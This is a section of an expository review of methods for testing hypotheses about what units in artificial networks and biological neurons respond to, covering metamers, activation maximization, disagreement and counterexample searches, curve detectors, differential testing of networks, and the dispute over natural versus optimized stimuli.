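To make a model metamer of a photograph x, the researcher starts from a different image and changes it until the chosen layer responds as it does to x. If the model discards the same information as human vision, people should see no important difference between the two images and should recognize the same object in both. Wang and Simoncelli's images with equal mean squared error were metamers for a model with a single output. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers for vision and hearing and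 found that the networks and biological systems differ in which stimuli they treat as the same.

Generating a metamer takes only one model, so metamers can expose a mistake that every available model shares, which a search for disagreements between models can't do. But metamers can't expose a model that discards too little information. A network that copied the pixels to its output would have no metamers, so no metamer test could refute it. A controversial stimulus could refute it if researchers used the network to predict labels or similarity judgments and a rival model predicted something else.

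## Network units and exact gradients, 2017 to 2026

The experiments with controversial stimuli used networks as hypotheses about human perception. Researchers also study the networks themselves. A claim about one unit in a network is much easier to test than a claim about a living neuron, because a computer can calculate the unit's response to any image.

### Exact responses and exact gradients

An artificial unit's response has no noise apart from rounding error. In the power formula given earlier, σ is therefore zero, so a single trial separates any two hypotheses whose predictions differ at all. A large difference is still worth searching for, because each hypothesis has a tolerance ε and a small prediction error may fall within it.

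Trials on a network are also fast. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepXplore*, a study of how to test neural networks as software, that one graphics card computed the output of VGG-16 and the gradient for an image in about 120 milliseconds. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps of gradient ascent for each image they synthesize, which would take two minutes at that speed. Ponce and colleagues, by comparison, needed up to three hours with a monkey to optimize images for one neuron.

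A network is a chain of simple operations, so the chain rule gives the exact derivative of a unit's response with respect to every pixel in one backward pass. The alternative is to estimate the derivative by nudging each pixel value up and down, as Golan and colleagues did for handwritten digits. The input to VGG-16 has 224 × 224 × 3 values, so two evaluations per value would come to 301,056 per step.

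Most of the recent experiments on neurons relied on a digital twin, and the search tended to favour images whose effect the twin overestimated. A search on an artificial unit uses the unit's own response instead of a twin's prediction, so if the final image looks strange, the unit does respond to something strange.

The researcher still has to decide which number to treat as the unit's response. Many networks pass each unit's weighted sum z through a rectifier, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The rectifier's gradient is zero when z is negative, so a gradient search that starts there can't move. Maximizing z itself avoids this problem.

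Classifier outputs have a related problem. The last layer computes a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A class's probability can therefore rise only because the other logits fall. If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.58. Lowering the other two logits to −3 raises that probability to 0.99, though the first logit is still 2. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by maximizing logits instead of probabilities, but they also mention another possible explanation, that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

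### Three searches

Each of the searches below climbs some quantity J(x) while keeping x among the admissible inputs A. A single step is

x ← Π_A(x + η ∇J(x))

where the projection Π_A replaces an input that has left A with the nearest one inside it. If A only requires pixel values between 0 and 1, for example, the projection sets a value of 1.1 back to 1. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a projection of this kind to define images that accentuate what a unit responds to.

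Activation maximization checks a hypothesis h where the unit responds most:

1. Set J = f and climb from several starting images.
2. At each endpoint x*, compare the prediction h(x*) with the response f(x*).
3. Reject h if any error exceeds ε.

Disagreement search compares two hypotheses:

1. Set J = h₁ − h₂ and climb from several starting images, then do the same for J = h₂ − h₁.
2. Take the endpoint with the largest gap.
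3. Compute the unit's response there once, and reject each hypothesis whose error exceeds ε.

Counterexample search attacks one hypothesis directly:

1. Set J = f − h and climb, to find inputs that excite the unit more than the hypothesis allows.
2. Set J = h − f and climb, to find inputs that should excite the unit but don't.
3. Reject h if either error exceeds ε.

The searches make different demands on the hypothesis and on the unit:

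| Search | Maximizes | Needs from the hypothesis | Needs from the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization | f(x) | A prediction for the final image | A gradient |
| Disagreement search | \|h₁(x) − h₂(x)\| | Two computable functions, with gradients | One response |
| Counterexample search | \|f(x) − h(x)\| | One computable function, with a gradient | A gradient |

A verbal label is enough for activation maximization, because a person can judge whether it fits the final image. The other two searches need a prediction at every step, so the label has to be turned into something a computer can evaluate. If the computer can't also differentiate it, the search can still use random changes or nudge pixels, but this takes many more evaluations.

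Disagreement search needs only the unit's recorded responses, so it also suits systems with no known gradient. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) describes a procedure that fits several candidate models to the data, computes the input signal that makes their outputs differ most, records the real response and repeats. The experiment compared three models of an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, by how well they predicted its electrical current. The procedure is close to Hunter and Reiner's 1965 rule, except that the stimulus is a signal that changes over time and software computes it during the experiment.

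Even when the unit's gradient is available, counterexample search doesn't replace the other methods, although it maximizes the error itself. A small example shows why.

### Two features that go together

Suppose that a unit's response depends on two image features, a and b, each between 0 and 1. They could be the amount of wheel and the amount of window in a picture. In natural images the two are nearly equal. The hypotheses are

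h₁ = ReLU(2a − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

so only wheels matter under h₁, while wheels and windows count equally under h₂. The predictions never differ by more than |a − b|. If a and b are always within 0.02 of each other in photographs, no photograph can separate the hypotheses by more than 0.02.

Activation maximization doesn't separate the two hypotheses either. If the unit follows h₂, the search ends at a = 1 and b = 1, where the response is 1. Both hypotheses predict this result, and searches from other starting points end at the same place.

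Disagreement search can start from a natural input such as (0.8, 0.8), where both hypotheses predict 0.6. The gradient of h₁ − h₂ there is (1, −1), so the search raises a and lowers b. Two steps of size 0.1 lead to (0.9, 0.7) and then (1, 0.6), where h₁ predicts 1 and h₂ predicts 0.6. Since a is then at its maximum, the search lowers only b until it reaches (1, 0), where h₁ predicts 1 and h₂ predicts 0. If the search maximizes h₂ − h₁ instead, it ends at (0.5, 1) with a gap of only 0.5, so the researcher uses (1, 0). A search starting at (0.2, 0.2) would fail because both predictions and their gradients are zero there.

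Now let the unit follow h₂ almost, but not quite, exactly:

f = ReLU(a + b − 1 + 0.02 · Σ sᵢxᵢ)

The sum runs over 1,000 other pixels. Each xᵢ is a pixel's deviation from grey, and each sᵢ is a fixed sign, +1 or −1, in no visible arrangement. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the extra term has a standard deviation of

0.02 × √1000 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

The signs mostly cancel, so h₂ is nearly perfect on natural inputs. It also does well in the disagreement search. Neither hypothesis depends on the 1,000 pixels, so the gradient for them is zero and the search doesn't change them. At (1, 0) the unit's response is within a few hundredths of zero, so h₁ is wrong by almost 1 and h₂ is nearly right.

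Counterexample search against h₂ gives a very different verdict. While both f and h₂ are above zero, changing a or b has no effect on f − h₂, so the search changes only the other pixels. The derivative for pixel i is 0.02sᵢ. If the researcher allows each pixel to change by at most 0.05, the search sets every xᵢ to 0.05sᵢ, and now nothing cancels:

0.02 × 1000 × 0.05 = 1.0

The unit responds with 1 when this pattern is added at (1, 0), but h₂ predicts 0. The pattern is faint static on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It moves the sum about 32 times as far as independent variation typically does, so photographs will not contain it by chance.

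The refutation is correct, because h₂ is false for any tolerance below 1 over a set of inputs that includes such patterns. But the same search gives h₁ a largest error of 1.5, so h₁ looks only 50% worse than h₂. If the search can change only a and b, the largest errors are about 1 for h₁ and a few hundredths for h₂. Reporting both results is sensible, because the restricted search measures how well a hypothesis handles the features it includes, while the full search also counts errors from everything it leaves out. Which result should decide whether to reject a hypothesis depends on the inputs it is meant to cover.

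Disagreement search avoided the static only because both hypotheses were short formulas. Trained networks used as hypotheses have their own sensitivities to such patterns, and the unrecognizable digits from pairs of discriminative networks suggest that the search will exploit them.

### A disagreement score for one unit

In the example, both hypotheses predicted responses on the same scale. In practice one may be a rating from 0 to 10 and the other a weighted sum of pixels, and then a gap between them means little. The controversiality score of Golan and colleagues avoided this because it compared probabilities. It can be adapted to a single unit by standardizing each prediction on natural inputs. What follows is such an adaptation, offered as an illustration, and not an established measure:

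zᵢ(x) = [hᵢ(x) − μᵢ] / σᵢ

c(x) = min{ z₁(x), −z₂(x) }

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of hypothesis i's predictions over a large set of natural inputs. The score is high when h₁ predicts an unusually strong response and h₂ an unusually weak one. A second search swaps their roles. Multiplying a hypothesis's predictions by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged.

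A plain difference, z₁ − z₂, would be less useful. If the two hypotheses predict responses 10 and 6 standard deviations above average, the difference is 4, even though both predict a very strong response. The minimum gives this case a score of −6.

If a is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in nature and b follows it closely, the predictions of both hypotheses in the example have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.32. At (1, 1), both standardized predictions are 2.3, so the score is −2.3. At (1, 0), they are 2.3 and −0.77, so the score is 0.77.

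The score can't go any higher here because h₂ never predicts less than zero. This ceiling is a serious drawback for selective units. If a hypothesis predicts a response of 1 to one natural image in a hundred and 0 to the rest, a prediction of 0 is only 0.1 standard deviations below average, so the score never exceeds 0.1, however strongly the two hypotheses disagree. Maximizing z₁(x) subject to z₂(x) ≤ 0 is better in such cases. The search for controversial sentences had a similar form.

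### Diverse optimization

In practice, researchers have tested artificial units mostly with activation maximization. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* made it a stronger test with the term that pushes several images to differ. For image m, the method computes a table called a Gram matrix from the responses of the channels in one layer:

Gₘ[i, j] = Σ rᵢ · rⱼ, summed over all positions in the image

where rᵢ is channel i's response at a position. An entry is large if two channels tend to respond strongly in the same places. The sum discards the places themselves, so two images with the same texture in different corners get nearly the same matrix, and moving a pattern around earns the search almost nothing. The diversity term is

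D = −Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ cos(Gₘ, Gₙ)

with each matrix written out as one long list of numbers. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The search maximizes the unit's response to all the images and D together.

With this method, each additional image is another test of a unit's label. The method changed one unit's label from "dog heads" to "fur" and revealed that another unit responds to both cats and cars. It also showed that a unit in a later layer responds to several kinds of ball.

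The extra images can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that requiring the images to differ sometimes adds unrelated objects, such as eyes, and that the images may differ in unnatural ways. In the balls example, the method didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Earlier researchers had clustered the network's responses to photographs, or had started the search from different photographs. Clustering can separate the types more naturally, but it depends on what the photographs contain. If all the optimized images look alike, that is some evidence for a single preference, though the search could have missed another.

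### Curve detectors

One of the most thorough examinations of a tuning hypothesis about artificial units is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). It covers ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, the classifier that also contains the car unit. The researchers expected to need a week and spent months. They split the statement that these units detect curves into four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself excites the unit, not something that usually accompanies curves.
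- Generality: the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: the unit has no second function.
- Family: together, the units cover all orientations.

Splitting the statement made it easier to refute. For example, a unit that responded to clock faces would fail on causality and generality even if nearly every photograph that activated it contained a curve. Clocks were common among the photographs that most activated unit 379, one of the ten.

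To test whether a unit responded only to curves, the researchers synthesized images with the diversity term and got curves every time. A search for strong responses would miss anything else the unit might respond to weakly, so they also sampled photographs across unit 379's whole range of responses. The unit responded in only 11 percent of cases. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the responses, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. Curves produced the strongest responses, but weaker responses often came from images in the other groups. Weighted by the size of the response, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's output.

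That leaves 45 percent to explain. The unit's weighted sum can be divided exactly among the units in the layer below, and when Cammarata and colleagues drew what those units had contributed, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. They conclude that the rest is mostly labelling error or misfiring on noisy images. They may well be right, but the hypothesis is unlikely to be refuted if every unexplained response prompts a closer search for a curve. Looking just as closely at images to which the unit did not respond would have been a more severe test.

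The drawn stimuli are better evidence. Cammarata and colleagues drew plain curves, without clocks or other objects, and varied their orientation and curvature. The drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and filling made little difference.

The researchers also tested a rival hypothesis, that the units might respond to any shape with the right orientation. This was plausible because the units tolerate a wide range of curvature and respond partly even to straight edges. The researchers drew angles made of two straight lines, then a series of shapes between an angle and a smooth arc. The peak response rose as the shapes became rounder. This amounts to a disagreement test with hand-drawn stimuli, because the rival hypothesis does not predict that rounding a corner would raise the response.

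Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawn curves shifted the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile and suspect that the full space of possible images contains worse cases, similar to the static in the two-feature example. "Responds to curves of a certain orientation" therefore describes the unit's broad behaviour well, but a formula that predicted a smooth response would be wrong in places, even for clean drawings.

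Drawn stimuli of this sort come from neuroscience, and others had already used them on networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018) tested artificial units with 362 shapes from recordings in monkeys' V4, to see whether the units were tuned to the position and curvature of parts of an outline, as earlier work had found in V4 neurons.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later study in the same series as the curve work, examined units that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture. These units can respond even when the texture changes within a single object, so images of such changes help distinguish this description from "detects object boundaries". Both descriptions would fit many photographs, because the units often respond at the edges of objects. Later work examined weighted combinations of units and found further curve features that fill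 some of the gaps in orientation left by the original units.

### Responses to absence

The optimum can't show what suppresses a unit, because the search removes it. Suppose that p and q measure the features of two similar dog breeds, and that

f = ReLU(p − q), h = ReLU(p)

Both functions reach 1 at p = 1 and q = 0, and they agree on any photograph that shows just one of the breeds. A counterexample search on h − f arrives at p = 1 and q = 1, where the hypothesis predicts 1 and the unit outputs 0.

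Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (*What is Missing?*, 2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's response. They recommend minimizing the unit's weighted sum as well as maximizing it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried minimization in 2017, and Karantzas and colleagues' least exciting inputs are the equivalent for neurons.

To test whether suppression of this kind carries over from one image to another, Hesse and colleagues used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

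1. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier's output, find the 100 photographs with the highest responses.
2. Cut small squares from other photographs and find those with the lowest responses.
3. Paste one of these squares into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs and measure the response again.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen squares as a control.

In VGG-19, the average response was 2.98 without a pasted square, 2.68 with a random square and 0.94 with a suppressing one. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers. The squares came from photographs, so the suppression doesn't depend on synthesized noise.

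The same experiment also tested the logical descriptions of units that Mu and Andreas had searched for earlier. Some of these include a "not", such as a unit that responds to water but not to blue things. Hesse and colleagues pasted in squares containing the excluded concept, and the response in VGG-19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random squares. The descriptions recorded which concepts a unit's responses didn't overlap with in photographs, but this did not predict how the unit would respond when those concepts were added.

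The suppressing squares had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 VGG-19 channels, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is less surprising than it sounds, because any unit with some negative weights has inputs that lower its weighted sum, and the experiment selected the squares with the lowest responses. The results show that an account based only on what excites a unit is nearly always incomplete, but not that every unit encodes the absence of a concept a person could name.

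In one of a few suggestive cases, a ResNet-50 channel that matters for recognizing Border collies responds to parts of those dogs and is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, a similar breed, which would help to distinguish the two. Hesse and colleagues hand-picked the squares they show, three out of eight, and say that this may make the channels look more orderly than they are.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then applied an established correction that penalizes a network for treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. This raised accuracy on pictures without patches from 51 to 77 percent. But when the researchers put patches beside the malignant lesions, the network recognized only 17 percent of them, because it still treated the absence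 of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalizing this as well raised the figure to 43 percent, so the correction was still incomplete.

### Networks as checks on one another

Disagreement search reached neural networks through software testing, two years before controversial stimuli. Programmers often give the same input to several programs that should do the same job and investigate any difference in their outputs. They call this differential testing, and it saves them from having to know the right answer in advance. Pei and colleagues applied it to networks in 2017 with a program called DeepXplore. It starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j at random and climbs

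J(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The sum keeps the other networks on the original answer while the next term pushes network j away from it. In the last term, fₙ is the output of a unit that no test so far has activated, so part of the search is activation maximization. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The search stops once network j gives a different class from the others.

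Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, by searching for inputs on which networks for the same task disagreed. In most of the image experiments, the search could only brighten or darken the whole picture. One driving network steered left on a road scene but right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version of it. From 2,000 starting inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, and at least 1,969 for each of the three ImageNet classifiers.

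The paper calls these disagreements errors and uses the networks' majority answer where a label is needed. No one checked the counted images, so the count doesn't show how many were still easy to recognize. It is also a poor measure of how many separate faults there are, because small changes to one such image can produce many more with the same cause. The term fₙ is meant to spread the search out. In one set of runs on digits, it raised the average distance between the new images and their originals from 238 to 283, while the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776.

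In one experiment, they knew in advance how two networks differed. They trained one copy of a digit network on normal data and another on data in which 30 percent of the nines were labelled "1". They then synthesized images that the first copy classified as a 9 and the second as a 1, and used the structural similarity index that Wang and Simoncelli had tested to find the most similar training images. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled images. The disagreements could therefore be traced to the actual difference between the networks, which is what a researcher hopes for when comparing hypotheses about a unit.

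They also measured how similar two networks can be before the search fails. Each comparison was between a small digit network and an altered version of it:

| Difference between the networks | Average steps to a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 of 60,000 training images | None found in 1,000 steps |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |

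A search that finds no disagreement doesn't show that two functions are the same, because they may differ only in a small region that the search didn't reach.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any mistake that all the networks share. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Meaningless digits later fooled both networks in a pair, which casts some doubt on that view. If the two networks had chosen the same class, differential testing would have missed the errors.

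Software testers mainly took up another idea from DeepXplore, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, which generalized coverage to finer criteria. *RobOT* (2021) reports that most testing methods by then, including DeepHunter and ADAPT, used coverage or a variant of it. Coverage doesn't test any claim about what a unit responds to, because a unit counts as covered after one response above a threshold, whatever caused it.

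### Counterexamples to circuits

Searching for counterexamples requires a hypothesis that a computer can evaluate on any input, and such hypotheses are rare for units deep inside a network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) constructed one for InceptionV1's curve detectors. They worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves, then rebuilt the procedure as a small artificial network that people can follow. This reconstruction gives a number for every image, which the label "curves" does not. A researcher can subtract that number from the original unit's response and use gradient ascent to find images that increase the difference.

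The closest published practice concerns language models. Researchers who study them look for circuits, small subsets of a network's parts that supposedly do a certain task on their own. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tests three well-known examples. In one of the tasks, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. To isolate the circuit, the experimenter replaces the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different input. The error is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions for the next word,

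KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the full model's probability for word w and q(w) is the circuit's. It is zero only if the two agree completely.

Earlier studies had mostly averaged a circuit's error over the task's inputs, which can hide bad failures on some of them. If the circuit's divergence from the full model is 0.01 on 95 inputs out of 100 and 3 on the other five, the mean is only 0.16. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* instead examines the inputs with the largest divergence, and finds that the circuit for completing names fails to match the full model on a significant fraction of inputs.

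These inputs belong to the task the circuit was meant to explain, so the circuit's proponents can't easily dismiss them as unnatural. But the test can only find failures among the inputs someone thought to include, while a search over all the pixels of an image would also find patterns like the static that refuted h₂.

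## The dispute over optimized inputs, 2005 to 2026

The static that refuted h₂ in the two-feature example was a pattern that no photograph would contain by chance. Some researchers would accept that refutation, while others would say it is irrelevant to how the unit normally works. Vision scientists had a similar argument in 2005, before anyone used deep networks to make images for neurons.

### Artificial and natural stimuli

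In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published an essay from each side. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, point out that researchers want to know how circuits process what animals encounter, but most of their ideas came from simple stimuli that vary in a few chosen ways. They consider natural stimuli "vital" for further progress. The case for this is strong if neurons are nonlinear, because a neuron's response to a landscape is then not the sum of its responses to the edges in it. An experimenter could test every bar and grating and still wrongly predict the neuron's response to the landscape.

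*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) agrees that a finished model has to predict responses to natural scenes, but objects to using them to build it. Features in a scene occur together in ways that nobody has fully described, so the experimenter can't tell which feature made a neuron fire.

The problem shows up in a standard method that averages the stimuli after weighting each one by the response it drew. If the features have mean zero and the neuron's response is r = w·x, the average is

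E[r·x] = C·w

where C is the table of covariances between the features. In random static the features are independent and equally variable, so C·w is proportional to w and the average reveals the neuron's weights. Now take two features such as wheels and windows, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.95. A neuron that responds only to wheels has w = (1, 0), but the average comes out as (1, 0.95), as if windows mattered nearly as much. Multiplying by the inverse of C corrects this, but any error in the measured difference between the two entries then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The correction also relies on the neuron being linear. Rust and Movshon stress that if the neuron's structure is unknown, the experimenter has to assume the form of the computation before removing the correlations.

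Their other argument is historical. By 2005, researchers knew of five properties of V1 responses that the standard Gabor models didn't capture, including adaptation to recent stimuli and suppression by patterns outside the receptive field. According to Rust and Movshon, experimenters found all five using synthetic rather than natural stimuli. When models fitted to natural images predicted V1 responses poorly, the simplest explanation was that they left out known mechanisms.

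They add that no response to a natural image had ever contradicted the updated model. This is weak support because, as they acknowledge, nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell. Without that fit, the model made no definite prediction that a cell's response could contradict. Later work reversed their recommended order with some success. Walker and colleagues fitted a network to photographs, tested it with synthetic images, and found preferences in mouse V1 that the Gabor formula excludes.

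On the other hand, a model can score well on natural images and still make basic errors. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a model of vision that scored well on a large database of natural images. Tests with artificial stimuli showed that it failed to reproduce simple facts about masking, the effect in which one pattern makes another harder to see. A modified version reproduced them and remained competitive on the database, so the database alone would hardly have shown which version was better.

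The two camps shared a goal. Dan and Rust both contributed to *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which called for models that predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. By that standard, a model should also predict responses to strange images. Rust and Movshon also accept stimuli chosen mainly for their effectiveness for exploring brain areas whose circuitry is unknown. Once model building begins, they want stimuli designed to test particular hypotheses. Movshon defended this view again at a later Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*.

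Optimized images are artificial, but the search determines what they contain, so they lack the control that Rust and Movshon valued in bars and gratings. By their distinction, activation maximization would count as exploration and disagreement search as testing.

### Whether people can predict a unit from its optimum

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, optimized images should help people predict the unit's responses.

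Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well example images help people predict what excites a channel of InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it very little, then picked which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. With images synthesized by the method of Olah and colleagues, the ten participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials. With photographs as the examples, they reached 92 percent and, when they were right, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without examples, they did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

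A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap, 72 versus 91 percent. When people saw only one strongly exciting image, the figures were 64 and 73 percent. Experience with networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the channels were random or hand-picked as easy to interpret, which weakens the suspicion that published examples are clear because they were selected.

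One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain what units do with natural inputs. That is reasonable, but a false hypothesis can predict responses to photographs almost perfectly, as with the car unit. The 92 percent therefore doesn't show that people understood what caused the responses.

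Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which causes matter more:

1. Take a photograph that strongly excites a channel.
2. Cover a square of 90 by 90 pixels where this lowers the response most.
3. In a second copy, cover a square where the response stays as high as possible.
4. Ask people which copy excites the channel more.

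A person who thinks a channel responds to whole dog faces, when it responds to eyes, may now choose wrongly. More than 300 crowd workers took part, each with one kind of example image. They chose correctly in 60 percent of trials without examples and in 67 percent with synthesized images. Accuracy was 66 or 67 percent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesized images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Two of the researchers also did the task, and their results followed the same pattern.

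Once the task required more than matching one photograph to another, the photographs no longer helped people more than the synthesized images did, but they didn't help less either. All the examples added only six or seven points to what people could guess from the covered pictures alone. These results don't support the claim that optimized images give people special access to causes, at least for this method and this network.

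A newer method alters existing photographs instead of starting from static. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, applied it to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the activity in a layer as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number zₖ multiplies a fixed direction wₖ. To show what feature k stands for, they changed the activity h at the positions where the feature was most active to

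h′ = h + (γ − 1)·zₖ·wₖ

and a decoder turned the result back into an image. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, and a larger γ exaggerates it. In one case, photographs suggested that a feature might stand for pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Exaggerating the feature brightened the tail towards white, which favours the first reading.

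Gu and colleagues then measured whether such images help. For each of 1,000 features, a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received some evidence about the feature and had to say which of two similar photographs activated it more. They repeated this for four image collections and two vision networks. These are the percentages of correct answers for one of the networks, DINOv3:

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
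|---|---|---|---|
| A description in words | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, with altered images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Across all eight combinations, adding weakly activating photographs to the strong ones raised average accuracy by 5.0 points, and adding the altered images raised it by another 1.0. The second gain was small but fairly consistent, appearing in seven of the eight combinations. It might be larger if the alterations worked better. Gu and colleagues found that changing a feature of this kind moved its activation in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases, so some of the images probably illustrated something else. The judge was a language model, and people might make better or worse use of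 the pictures.

All three studies measure how well someone can form a hypothesis from images, but none tests whether an optimized image would expose errors in an existing hypothesis.

### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the images without asking people to interpret them. They reasoned that if the optimized image for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. For each layer of InceptionV1, they computed three average correlations between patterns of activity: ρₛ for two photographs of the same class, ρ_d for photographs of different classes, and ρᵥ for a photograph and the optimized image of its class. The score is

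S = (ρᵥ − ρ_d) / (ρₛ − ρ_d)

A score of 1 means the optimized image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference is harmless, because an optimized image of a cat may have odd colours or edges. But the low scores extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a good optimized image of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimized images don't explain how the network processes natural ones.

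The check may be too strict because its correlation covers every unit in a layer, including units that respond to grass, sky or lighting and have little effect on the "cat" output. Such units can account for part of the correlation between two photographs of cats, but an optimized image usually has no ordinary background. Weighting each unit by its contribution to the "cat" output would make the check fairer. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images mislead, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

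Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on any particular network. Suppose that f takes values between 0 and 1 on images whose pixels also lie between 0 and 1. A researcher knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. For any other image, guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

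The theorem is that, for most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever rule the researcher uses, it will be wrong by at least that much at some input for some function of the same kind with the same extremes.

Knowing a unit's minimum and maximum, and the inputs that produce them, isn't enough to work out its response to other inputs, even when the unit depends on a single variable x between 0 and 1. Suppose f₁ rises steeply from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.1, then slowly to 1 at x = 1, while f₂ rises slowly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.9, then steeply to 1 at x = 1. A small ReLU network can compute either function. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f₁ is about 0.94 and f₂ is about 0.06.

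Geirhos and colleagues work out what the extremes guarantee if the researcher also knows what kind of function f is:

| What the researcher knows about f | Exact value of f(x)? | Value within a chosen error? | Nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to reduce its error on data | No | No | No |
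| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise linear | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for linear functions with several inputs is surprising, because Erhan and colleagues' formula recovers a linear unit's weights from its optimum. The results differ because they allow different inputs. For example, when a and b are between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), even though at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. If the inputs must instead lie within distance 1 of zero, the maximum moves to about (0.99, 0.11) for the first function and (0.11,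 0.99) for the second, so its location reveals the weights. Choosing a better set of inputs therefore removes the ambiguity for a linear unit, but not for deeper units.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it describes the worst case. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right in 82 percent of trials with synthesized images, which would be impossible if real units behaved like the worst-case functions. Photographs have the same weakness in principle, because a unit's responses to 10,000 of them guarantee nothing about its response to the next one unless the researcher assumes something about the function.

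### Refuting a claim without knowing the function

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. Their experiment and theorem are compatible with using such an image to refute a claim. The theorem concerns reconstructing a whole function from its extremes, whereas refuting a claim requires only one admissible input for which the claim's prediction is wrong.

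The optimized image is evidence against the hypothesis even though it differs from a photograph. If the image excites the unit along an unusual path, then such a path exists, which contradicts the hypothesis that there is none.

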